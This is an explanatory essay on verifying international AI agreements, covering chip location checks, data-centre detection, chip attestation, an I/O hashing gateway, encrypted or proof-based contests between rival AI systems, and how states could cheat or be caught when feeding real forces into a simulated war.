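In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate shipping documents as the weakest way to locate chips, because sellers can forge them and the chips become harder to trace once a foreign reseller takes over. They consider site visits highly effective but expensive.

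Visiting inspectors can still be fooled. According to a 2026 indictment, three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme allegedly used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors. They recommend testing whether the equipment works. A timed calculation would do this well, because a dummy server can't multiply matrices. Nuclear inspectors have no such simple test for a dummy warhead.

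Another proposal is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back a small random sample of chips. As with sealed warhead records, asking for 45 will probably expose an owner who has moved 5 percent of the chips. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but the host could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

Inspectors can also check a working chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a reply reaches the inspector's server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. This method wouldn't have helped with the boxes at Megaspeed, because a chip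 has to be running to reply.

### Looking for data centres nobody has declared

All these checks start from a list of known chips, so inspectors have to find any others by looking for the buildings that house them. Satellite images work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Data centres of that size need cooling plants that are unusually large for their buildings. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

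Satellites would probably miss the 400 chips in the example, because the chips would draw only about 0.4 megawatts. Smaller data centres use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records also work better for finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws steady power day and night, whereas most businesses use less at night. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate individually. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

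How much this matters depends on the size of cluster an agreement has to detect. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Enforcing that rule would depend heavily on informants, intelligence agencies and purchase records. A limit of 100,000 would be far easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to hide, although they don't think inspectors could completely rule out a secret one.

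*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips by how close they are to working. The table combines some of these ratings with ratings from Avellar and Grunewald and from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | State in 2026 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Works now | Leaves out machines that the host owns |
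| Sales and shipping documents | Works now, but easy to defeat | Forgery and resale |
| Site visits | Works now | Cost, and only covers known sites |
| Random return requests | Possible within about a year | Only covers registered chips |
| Location checks by reply time | Possible within about a year | Misses chips in storage |
| Satellite images | Works above about 10 megawatts | Small sites |
| Electricity data | Works for rough detection | Many other steady users |
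| Meters built into chips | Needs research | Rivals may not trust the chips |

Ansari concludes that the tools most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Built-in meters, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread.

### Signed statements from a chip

Inspectors may also want to know what the declared chips are doing. A treaty might ban training runs above a certain size, or a bargaining agent might claim that all its compute is free for use in a conflict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the host accounts for so much of its chip time that too little is left for a violation. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the host can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 equal about 280 chips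 running all month.

One source of evidence for a party's account of its computing power is attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When an inspector sends a random number, the chip hashes the software it has loaded, combines the hash with the number and signs the result. The random number shows that the statement is new, and the signature identifies the chip, provided nobody has copied the secret key. Location checks can use the same signatures to confirm that the right chip is replying.

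Some Nvidia chips can already attest to their software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes going further by attaching a separate processor to each AI chip. This processor would issue "receipts" showing what data the chip had processed and how. Inspectors could combine the receipts from thousands of chips to confirm how a company had trained a model. According to the paper, the designers still need a way to ensure that nobody slips in extra work, for example by disguising it as training data.

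Rivals have good reasons to distrust these statements. The company that makes the chips could keep copies of the keys or build in a secret way to forge signatures. So China would have to trust an American company's chips, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese company's. The host could also attack the chips physically, because they are in its own building. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite a cheap attack that also works against Nvidia's version. Nvidia says it doesn't design that protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. A host that extracted the keys could sign statements for chips that it had sold or that no longer worked.

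Chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and the machine's owner can reset or falsify them. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Such traces would be enough if inspectors could examine the chips regularly, but they wouldn't help against a flaw built in by the manufacturer. The Princeton researchers avoided electronics in their warhead test for the same reason.

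### A gateway that hashes everything

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead of the chips. All data entering or leaving a data centre would pass through a gateway that records a hash of it. The host would keep the data itself, and could later have to show that the data matched the work the host had declared.

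The design works as follows:

1. Inspectors confirm that every connection to the outside world goes through the gateway.
2. The gateway replaces parts of each message that the sender could otherwise choose freely, such as certain numbers in the header, and sends messages on a fixed schedule. This makes it harder to hide information in them.
3. It hashes the contents of the messages in groups and sends the inspector only the hashes.
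4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The host sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. The inspector learns the outcome but doesn't see the data.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplies. The cable carrying the hashes has an optical splitter, a simple part that diverts some of the light to give the host a copy of everything the inspector receives. The host can then confirm that only hashes leave the building. Other splitters let the inspector check the host's parts of the gateway. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them so that neither side can control the result.

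The inspector needs to check surprisingly few records. If the host has misreported 0.1 percent of them, 3,200 random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

This is true no matter how much data passes through the gateway. But if the host has falsified only one record in a million, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a falsified record. The method is therefore suited to catching large, sustained workloads.

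Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway. They estimate a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The main technical weakness is that AI systems can give slightly different outputs when they repeat the same work, so a rerun may not match exactly even if the host was honest. The inspector has to allow for small mismatches, which leaves some room to hide information. Software that gives identical results every time would largely solve the problem, and some AI developers have started to use it.

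The gateway is also meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building, so it wouldn't directly detect work whose results stayed inside. Other sensors might help, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone place only a weak limit on how much computing a machine has done. The gateway monitors only the data centre it is attached to, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared sites to others.

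### What inspectors would learn

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that monitoring AI compute would raise the same problem, and that better monitoring could make it worse.

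An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a state can deploy its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even brief summaries could reveal, over several months, how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Daley expects hosts to respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

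Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they describe six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and external sensors. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods would analyse sensitive data confidentially, for example on small clusters that both sides had secured.

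Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a host would have to defeat all of them to cheat without being caught. They acknowledge that many of the technical systems don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them. States could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner, but these work only if somebody who knows about a violation reports it or lies unconvincingly when interviewed.

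The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different secrets. Baker and colleagues mainly want to protect models, data and code, and their approach might do that well. Daley worries more about rivals learning a state's capacity and timing, which inspectors sometimes need to know. A secure cluster can hide what a company's chips have computed, but if a state publicly proves that it has no more than 50,000 chips, its rivals learn the limit of its strength, which is the kind of fact the British Admiralty wanted to hide in 1932.

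Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the fact inspectors need from everything else, and to let the host check what was collected and kept. Daley calls this "filterability" and accepts that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state. Even if it worked, it couldn't hide that inspectors came to check.

A host that only wants to prove its strength can reveal much less. It chooses how many chips to use in a timed calculation, so it can demonstrate 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and keep the rest of its capacity secret.

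## An encrypted contest between rival AI systems

A timed calculation shows how much computing power a host has, but not how capable its AI systems are. The host could prove a system's capability by giving its rival a copy to test, but then the rival would have the system too. In December 2016, a participant in a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, proposed a way for two countries to find out which has the better AI system while keeping both systems encrypted. The proposal was meant to make war less likely by helping countries avoid misjudging each other's AI.

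### The millionaires' problem

The proposal builds on a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither wants to reveal how much they have.

Suppose Alice has $6 million, Bob has $8 million, and each knows that the other has between $1 million and $10 million. Alice puts a slip of paper in each of ten numbered boxes. The slips in boxes 1 to 6 say "yes" and the rest say "no". Out of her sight, Bob opens only box 8, because he has $8 million, and destroys the others. His slip says "no", so he learns that Alice has less than $8 million. When he shows her the slip, she learns that he has more than $6 million but not how much more.

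Yao's solution works much the same way, but with encrypted numbers instead of boxes, and the mathematics prevents Bob from reading more than one. Yao later found a way for two parties to calculate any function of their secrets and reveal only the result.

These methods keep the inputs secret but don't check that they're true. Alice could fill the boxes as if she had $9 million. In the 2016 proposal, the two numbers are the AI systems' scores on the same test, which come from running the systems, so a host can't claim a score its system didn't get.

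### Calculating with encrypted numbers

To run a rival's system without being able to read it, a country would need homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, use a scheme whose basic idea fits in one line. To encrypt a number m with a secret key s, the host picks a random number a and a small random error e, and publishes a together with

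b = −a·s + m + e (mod Q)

Working with remainders after division by Q, anyone who knows s can calculate a·s + b, which gives m + e.

For a toy example, let s = 7 and Q = 10,000, and multiply every message by 100 so that small errors don't matter. To encrypt 5, the host might pick a = 1,234 and e = 3, which gives b = 1,865. To encrypt 3, it might pick a = 4,321 and e = −2, which gives b = 51. A rival without the key can add the two pairs to get (5,555, 1,916) without seeing the 5 or the 3. The host decrypts the sum by computing 5,555 × 7 + 1,916 = 40,801, which leaves a remainder of 801 when divided by 10,000. Dividing 801 by 100 gives 8.01, which rounds to 8.

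Real schemes replace these numbers with polynomials that typically have 65,536 coefficients. Multiplication is also possible, but each multiplication reduces Q, and after several the computer must run a slow refresh called bootstrapping. In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allowed any number of additions and multiplications. Neural networks consist mostly of these two operations, and polynomials can approximate the rest.

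The 2016 proposal cited CryptoNets, an early neural network that worked on encrypted data. *Cryptographic and auxiliary approaches relevant for AI* describes Andrew Trask's related suggestion to encrypt a whole network so that its owner could train it on insecure computers without anyone stealing it.

### The contest

The proposed contest has four steps:

1. Each country encrypts its best AI system and gives the encrypted copy to the other.
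2. Each commits to a random seed. As with the data-centre gateway, the two sides then reveal and combine their seeds, and a program generates the test questions from the result.
3. Each country runs both encrypted systems on the questions and calculates both scores, which stay encrypted.
4. The countries decrypt only the answer to the question of which score is better.

The countries combine the seeds by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If either seed is random, so is the result, and neither side can steer the test towards questions it has practised. Both countries do the same calculation on the same encrypted data, so neither has to trust the other's report.

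The proposal doesn't specify who holds the decryption key. One solution is to split the key so that decrypting anything requires both countries to cooperate. Each country would then have to refuse to help decrypt anything except the final result.

Rematches would reveal more than a single contest. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a country could enter a series of deliberately weakened systems against the same rival system, halve the range of possible scores each time, and find the rival's score in about seven contests. The two sides would need to agree on how many rematches to allow.

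### What each side learns

According to the proposal, each country learns most by entering its best system. For example, country A's best system might score 80 and a weak one 40, while country B's two systems might score 70 and 30.

| | B enters its best (70) | B enters a weak system (30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A enters its best (80)** | A wins. B learns that A is ahead. | A wins. B learns only that A can beat B's weak system. |
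| **A enters a weak system (40)** | B wins. A learns only that B can beat A's weak system. | A wins. B learns only that A can beat B's weak system. |

The top-left result is the only one from which either country can learn who is really ahead, and only B, the loser, learns it. B knows that it entered its best system and lost, so A must have a better one. A can't be as sure, because B might have held back a stronger system. A contest can therefore prove the winner's possession claim but not the loser's completeness claim.

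A country that wants to know whether it is behind should enter its best system, because it would learn almost nothing from losing with a weak one.

This argument covers what a country learns from the contest but not what it reveals. If A suspects that it is ahead, it may lose on purpose so that B doesn't speed up its research. The proposal gives two replies. The first is that an overconfident B might start a war. The second is that if A knows B is behind, B probably knows it too, so A would gain little from the trick. War is a real risk for A, but the second reply is weak because A's spies may be better than B's.

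Even the suspicion of such a trick makes a win less informative. Suppose B starts with even odds of being ahead, enters its best system and wins. If a leading A always enters its best system, B can be certain that it is ahead. If a leading A would hide its best system half the time, the chance that B is ahead is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

If a leading A would always hide it, B's win leaves the odds at 50 percent.

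### When winning pays

A settlement that rewards the winner gives both sides a better reason to enter their best systems. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and the winner of the contest gets $60 and the loser $40. In the example above, A gets $60 with its best system whatever B enters, but only $40 if it enters its weak system against B's best. B gets $40 against A's best system whichever system it enters, but against A's weak system it gets $60 with its best system and $40 with its weak one, so neither side can gain by entering a weaker system.

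A might still hide its best system if secrecy is worth more than $20 to it. The contest makes that less likely, because it reveals only who is ahead. But the division is crude, since the winner gets $60 whether it leads by one point or fifty. Revealing the margin would allow a fairer division, though it would also show each side how far ahead or behind it is.

### A reason to strike first

One critic of the proposal pointed out that nuclear inspections usually check whether a country has stayed under a cap, whereas the contest would only show which side is stronger. The critic imagined the United States and the Soviet Union learning during the Cold War only whose arsenal was better, and thought the stronger side might decide to strike while it could.

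In reply, the proposer alluded to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when it was actually behind. A trustworthy ranking could have corrected the mistake. The critic answered that whichever side learned it was behind would speed up the arms race.

Fearon's bargaining example helps show when a ranking would make a settlement easier. In it, no deal is possible if both sides put their chances of winning a war at 75 percent. Suppose that after the contest the winner puts its chances in a war at 90 percent and the loser at 40. After the $20 cost of fighting, war is worth $70 to the winner and $20 to the loser, so both would prefer any split that gives the winner between $70 and $80. The ranking makes a deal possible even though it makes the winner more confident. If the winner had moved to 95 percent and the loser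 only to 50, they would have held out for $75 and $30, and no deal would have been possible.

The loser of an honest contest gets the firmer evidence, which makes the first outcome more plausible. But a ranking does not address Fearon's other main cause of war, a coming shift in power. A leader would have more reason to fear such a shift if even a modest lead in AI could win a war. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, imagines advanced AI producing swarms of tiny drones that could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, and concludes that it "would simply be no contest."

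### What to put on the test

Another critic doubted that a test suited to the contest would measure what makes an AI system useful in war. A program has to generate the contest's questions and mark the answers without human help. That works for mathematics or programming, but less well for judging whether a general should trust an intelligence report.

Random questions also don't prevent a country from training its system for the type of question it expects. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns of the same problem in safety testing, where a developer that knows a test in detail can "teach to the test". Safety inspectors can keep their questions secret, but rivals in a contest have to agree on the program that generates theirs.

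If the two sides plan to settle a dispute by simulation, the natural test of their AI systems is that simulation. Each system could command the same forces in a series of randomly generated battles, and the system that did better would win. This test would measure skill at the task that decides the settlement, although skill in the simulator may differ from skill in a real war. It would also take far more computation than a list of questions.

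### The price of encryption

The most practical objection in 2016 was that encrypted software runs so slowly that an AI system might be obsolete before it finished the test. The proposer thought governments would accept even a hundredfold increase in cost for something this important.

The actual increase is much larger. In *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* (2009), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Gentry's scheme "an amazing piece of work", but wrote of uses such as filtering encrypted email for spam, "Maybe someday, but not in my lifetime". By 2026, 20 research systems could run language models under homomorphic encryption. The largest model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). *SoK*, a review of this work by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), puts the slowdown at roughly 10,000 times. At that rate, a task that takes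 an AI system an hour would take more than a year.

Only a fifth of the surveyed implementations run standard, unmodified models with the whole prompt encrypted. A modified model may be good enough for a commercial service, but in a contest the host would be entering a different system from the one it wanted to test.

Park and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on eight consumer graphics cards. They gave it 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) and encrypted only the last 128. The model then took 33 seconds to produce each new token, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half hours.

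A contest would be slower still. In this kind of service, the computer running the model can read its weights, and only the user's text is secret. In a contest, the rival runs the model, so the weights must be encrypted too. The computer would often have to multiply two encrypted numbers, which Park and colleagues describe as taking much more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, another review, also found no design that keeps the whole process confidential, from query to answer, when a system looks things up while answering.

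### Proving a score instead

A host can avoid most of this overhead by running its system on its own computers and proving the result. It would commit to the model's weights before seeing the questions, run the model, and commit to the model's score. It would then give a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model had earned that score. The two sides could compare scores using Yao's method, each proving that it had entered the score it committed to. Neither would send the other its model, even in encrypted form.

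The proof has to cover a huge number of multiplications and additions. Many systems handle these with a method called sumcheck, which lets an inspector check a long sum without adding it up. For example, suppose the host claims that the values of f(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 10.

1. The host adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The inspector checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
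2. The inspector picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 14. The host sends f(5, y) = 6 + 2y, and the inspector checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 14.
3. The inspector picks a random y, say 7, where this formula gives 20. The last check is that f(5, 7) is also 20.

If the host had claimed 11, it would have needed a false formula to pass the inspector's first check. As in the warhead-passport proofs, a false formula almost never matches the true one at a random point, so the error would carry into the next step. Each step halves the remaining terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only about 20 steps. In an AI proof, the host's earlier commitments help provide the value for the last check, so the inspector doesn't have to see the model.

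The host still has to account for every intermediate value in the model's calculation, which makes proving much slower than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares recent systems, including zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's calculation on 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable reports a far faster system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second.

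The table applies the reported speeds to a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The models and equipment differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Method | Model size | Equipment | Time for 1,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homomorphic encryption (Park and colleagues) | 7 billion | Eight RTX 4090s | 191 days |
| Proof with DeepProve | 0.27 billion | One processor server | 4 days |
| Proof with zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 | 2.3 days |
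| Proof with Attestable's system | 31 billion | One H100 | 2.6 hours |

A contest based on proofs therefore looks feasible for models of this size. The best AI systems are probably much larger and may produce far more text per answer, but a government could use thousands of chips. Software bugs may be a bigger obstacle than speed. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for testing, a proof still passed after someone changed the model's weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

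*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that requires much less computation. The host commits to the value of every neuron in the calculation. The inspector picks a random output neuron, asks for the values that feed into it, and checks that they produce the neuron's committed value when combined with the model's committed weights. The inspector then picks one of those earlier neurons and repeats the check, working backwards to the input. Checking isolated neurons worked badly because the discrepancies appeared mostly in the later layers when the host had used a different model.

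This approach reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But it reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, and its main guarantee protects only against the use of a substantially different model. Rivals would probably want the slower proofs for the contest.

Specialised hardware is another option. Andreoletti, Lelli and Leidi (2026) describe protected areas inside chips as the way to run large models confidentially today, and homomorphic encryption as a long-term goal. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have shown how organisations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from each. Harack doubts that current chips could protect secrets from a determined great power, and suggests a secure data centre that both sides oversee.

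### A correct answer from the wrong model

A proof of this kind shows that the committed model produced the answers, but not how large or advanced the model is. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company chooses a large model's weights so that it does no more than a much smaller one, and the proof still passes. This would deceive a customer who had paid for a large model. It matters less in a contest, because if a small model wins, its score still reflects how well it performed.

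The proof also cannot show that the host entered its best model. The host could keep a better one on an undeclared computer, and no calculation on the entered model would reveal it. A treaty that banned AI systems above a certain level of skill would need inspectors to look for such computers. A settlement that gives the winner more may not need them, because the host has an incentive to enter its best model.

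The host might also enter a model that it wouldn't use in a conflict. Anchuri and colleagues mention companies that use a biased model for customers but switch to a fair one for an audit. A country could similarly enter a system that spends a week and a million dollars of computing time on each question, which would be useless to a commander who needs an answer in a minute. Limits on time and computing power for each answer would rule out such a system.

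If the two sides then settle their dispute in a simulator, each can prove that all its decisions there come from the model it entered in the contest. They can't enforce this in a real war, where a country could switch to a newer system at any time. A country might also have entered an ally's model, running on the ally's computers. The ally could later withdraw it, just as a chip owner could take back chips that a host had rented to pass a timed calculation.

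## Tying the inputs of a simulated conflict to real forces

A contest can show which of two AI systems scores higher, but a war between them would also depend on weapons, factories, power and plans. One participant in an online discussion about cooperation between AIs proposed that two agents on the brink of war agree on a procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a simulated war, and commit in advance to accept the result. A participant in another discussion suggested that the two sides first sign a treaty for every possible result. If the simulator then gives one side a 60 percent chance of winning, that side might get 60 percent of whatever they were fighting over.

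The agents have to sign before the simulation because a side that had seen a bad result would want to reject it. The loser might also learn from the result that its rival has a secret weapon, but by then it would owe the payment.

One sceptic suspected that agents too uncertain about each other to strike a bargain might also be too uncertain to agree to a simulation. Fey and Ramsay's result supports this, because agents can refuse the simulation, but the result doesn't apply to agents that can prove their strength.

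Suppose that the simulator is accurate and that both sides will carry out whatever the treaty requires. They still need true inputs.

### From a hangar to the simulator

Suppose B enters 500 attack drones into the simulation. That number should rest on real drones in a hangar, a measurement of them, a commitment to the measurement, and a calculation that uses the committed figure. B can cheat at any of these four points.

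Some of the drones may be spoofs, such as shells without motors. Inspectors can pick drones at random and ask B to fly them. If a tenth of the drones are shells, about 20 checks will probably expose the fraud, as with warhead records. Flying a drone is much easier than testing a warhead, although the flights reveal something about the drones' speed and handling.

Even if the drones are genuine, B may not own them all, or inspectors may count some of them twice. An ally could lend B 200 drones for the week of the inspection, or B could move the same 200 from base to base ahead of the inspectors. Tagging the drones and counting at all bases on the same day prevents double counting, but a tag doesn't show who owns a drone. If the ally would also lend its drones in a real war, the simulator should include them. The inspectors would then need to check that the ally hasn't promised the same drones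 to anyone else.

B can also count one resource twice. Suppose a data centre and a weapons factory each need 100 megawatts to run at full output, and B has only one 100-megawatt power station to supply them. B can run either one at full output, but not both. If B enters both in the simulation at full output, the simulated B is stronger than the real one. Inspectors can catch this by asking B to run both at full output at the same time.

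After an honest count, B might still commit to 600. As with Yao's millionaires, cryptography alone can't stop it from lying. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, point out that a liar may even be the only one to learn the true answer. Suppose the simulator gives A a winning chance of a/(a + b), where a and b are the strengths the two sides enter. The true strengths are 120 and 80, so A's real chance is 60 percent. If A enters 180, both sides see 69 percent, but A can use its own entry to work out that b is 80 and then calculate its real chance.

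An honest A could calculate B's strength in the same way, so if the simulator takes only one figure per side, each side can learn the other's. With hundreds of figures per side, the result would reveal much less about each one.

Inspectors can tie the commitment to the count by watching B make the commitment and then signing it. If the inspectors work for A, however, A already knows the number, so the commitment fixes it without hiding it from A. Keeping the number from A would require a device that takes the reading, seals it and signs it. Both sides would have to trust that device, which is the same problem that information barriers have in warhead inspections. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues outline one possible source of such readings, analog sensors that measure how much work each chip does.

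A signed figure also goes out of date. B might sell some of its drones or lose them in a storm. Each commitment therefore needs a date, and the simulator should reject any that are too old. The age limit should depend on how quickly the figure can change. A power station takes years to build, whereas a factory that makes 20 drones a day can double a fleet of 500 in 25 days.

Finally, B could show everyone a signed commitment to 500 drones and then feed 600 into the simulator. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) deals with this problem in a system where several computers calculate with secret data. If an input has to match an earlier commitment, it isn't enough for the host to declare the right hash. The program that loads the data must hash exactly the bytes it passes on. The two sides then need a proof that

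p = S(x_A, x_B, s)

Here S is the simulator, x_A and x_B are the two sides' inputs, s is a random seed for chance events in battle, and p is A's chance of winning. The proof must also show that every input matches a recent signed commitment. Neither side knows the other's inputs, so the two sides would have to do the calculation jointly, using methods like Yao's.

### A simulator run on a secret design

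Google has already published a proof that a simulator ran correctly on a secret input, though the input held only one party's secret. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, March 2026) reported that future quantum computers could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than previously estimated. Google's researchers had designed an efficient quantum circuit, the sequence of operations such a computer would carry out, and wanted to warn people without giving attackers the design.

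Google ran a simulator that tested a quantum circuit and measured its size, and published a zero-knowledge proof of the result (Trail of Bits, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026).

According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), one version of the circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 17 million operations. Google published the circuit's hash and proved that the circuit gave the right answer in 9,024 tests. The hash determined the tests, so Google couldn't simply choose easy ones, and any change to the circuit would have changed the tests. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 0.01 percent chance (0.999^9024) of passing them all.

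A dishonest host could still keep altering its design until it happened to get 9,024 easy tests, though this might take thousands of attempts. Once two rivals have both sealed their inputs, they can avoid the problem by combining random seeds, as in the encrypted contest.

The program itself also has to be sound. Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited bugs in Google's program to get a false claim past the check. Google has since fixed those bugs. A war simulator would probably be much larger than Google's program and harder to check for bugs.

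### Inputs a host can demonstrate

The table lists demonstrations that could support a possession claim for six kinds of input.

| Input | Possible demonstration | Does it prove possession? | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Timed calculation with outside connections cut | Yes | Who owns the chips |
| Weapons | Counts and random trials, or comparison with a reference item for warheads | Yes for many conventional weapons, partly for warheads | How well they would work in battle |
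| Factories | Production run with inspectors present | Yes, if the run is long enough | Whether supplies would last in wartime |
| Power supply | Generators running at full load through a meter | Yes | Fuel stocks and damage from attacks |
| Software | Zero-knowledge proof of a test score or a working exploit | Yes, if the proof system can handle the program | Whether the rival can defend against it |
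| Plans | Sealed plan, with a proof of how it performs in the simulator | Only inside the simulator | Whether the equipment it needs exists |

Factories need a long test because the host can prepare for it. Suppose a factory can make 20 drones a day from scratch but has 1,000 half-finished ones in storage. It could deliver 50 a day for about 33 days before those ran out. Inspectors could shorten the test by checking the stockpile first or by following parts through the whole factory.

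A host can prove that it has a plan by committing to one, but anyone can write a plan. The simulator can test whether the plan would work with the forces the plan assumes, but not whether those forces exist. If the plan relies on 50 landing craft, the landing craft need their own signed commitment.

### How accurate the figures must be

Because war is costly, the inputs don't have to be exact.

Suppose A has a strength of 120 and B has a strength b between 80 and 80(1 + u), where u measures how uncertain A is about B's strength. As before, A wins with probability p = 120/(120 + b). Let x be the share that a settlement gives A.

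As in the bargaining model at the start, where c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize, neither side does better by fighting if

p − c_A ≤ x ≤ p + c_B

One value of x has to satisfy this for every possible B. The left side is largest against the weakest B, which gives A its highest chance, p_max. The right side is smallest against the strongest B, which gives A its lowest chance, p_min. A suitable x therefore exists only if p_max − c_A ≤ p_min + c_B, which means

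p_max − p_min ≤ c_A + c_B

The gap between A's best and worst odds must be no larger than the combined costs of war. With costs of 0.05 on each side, or 0.10 in total:

| u | B's strength | A's chance of winning | Gap | Shares for A that work for every B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80 to 84 | 0.588 to 0.600 | 0.012 | 0.550 to 0.638 |
| 40% | 80 to 112 | 0.517 to 0.600 | 0.083 | 0.550 to 0.567 |
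| 120% | 80 to 176 | 0.405 to 0.600 | 0.195 | None |

The limit in this example is u = 50 percent, where the strongest possible B equals A and the gap is exactly 0.10. This margin is generous, because if B could grow by up to 3 percent a month, a figure that was perfectly accurate at first would stay within the limit for more than a year.

The margin depends on how sensitive the simulator is to strength. If A's chance were a²/(a² + b²), so that a lead in strength counted for more, 40 percent uncertainty would produce a gap of 0.158, and no single division would work for every B. Less destructive wars also require more accurate figures. With combined losses of 0.01, even 5 percent uncertainty would be too much under the original formula. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) proves more generally that if two agents are unsure of each other's fighting potential and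 fighting destroys little enough, any contract between them leaves some chance of conflict.

B can establish the lower figure, 80, with a possession proof. The upper figure has to come from a completeness proof or from A's own estimate of what B could be hiding. Crediting B with only the 80 it has proved would stop it from exaggerating, but A would then get 0.60, and a B whose real strength was above about 98 would rather fight.

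The condition is strict because the deal has to beat war for A even if A later learns exactly how strong B is. If A has to decide without knowing B's strength, it can only compare the deal with the average outcome of war. Suppose u is 120 percent and B's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 176. A's average chance of winning is then 0.49, so war is worth 0.44 to it on average. If A asks for 0.455, B will accept whatever its strength, and A will do slightly better than it would on average by going to war.

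But if A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, it does better on average by asking for about 0.52. B accepts if its strength is below about 134 and fights if it is stronger, so B fights 44 percent of the time. That demand is worth 0.463 to A on average, compared with 0.455 for the safe demand. With u at 40 percent, A's best choice is the safe demand.

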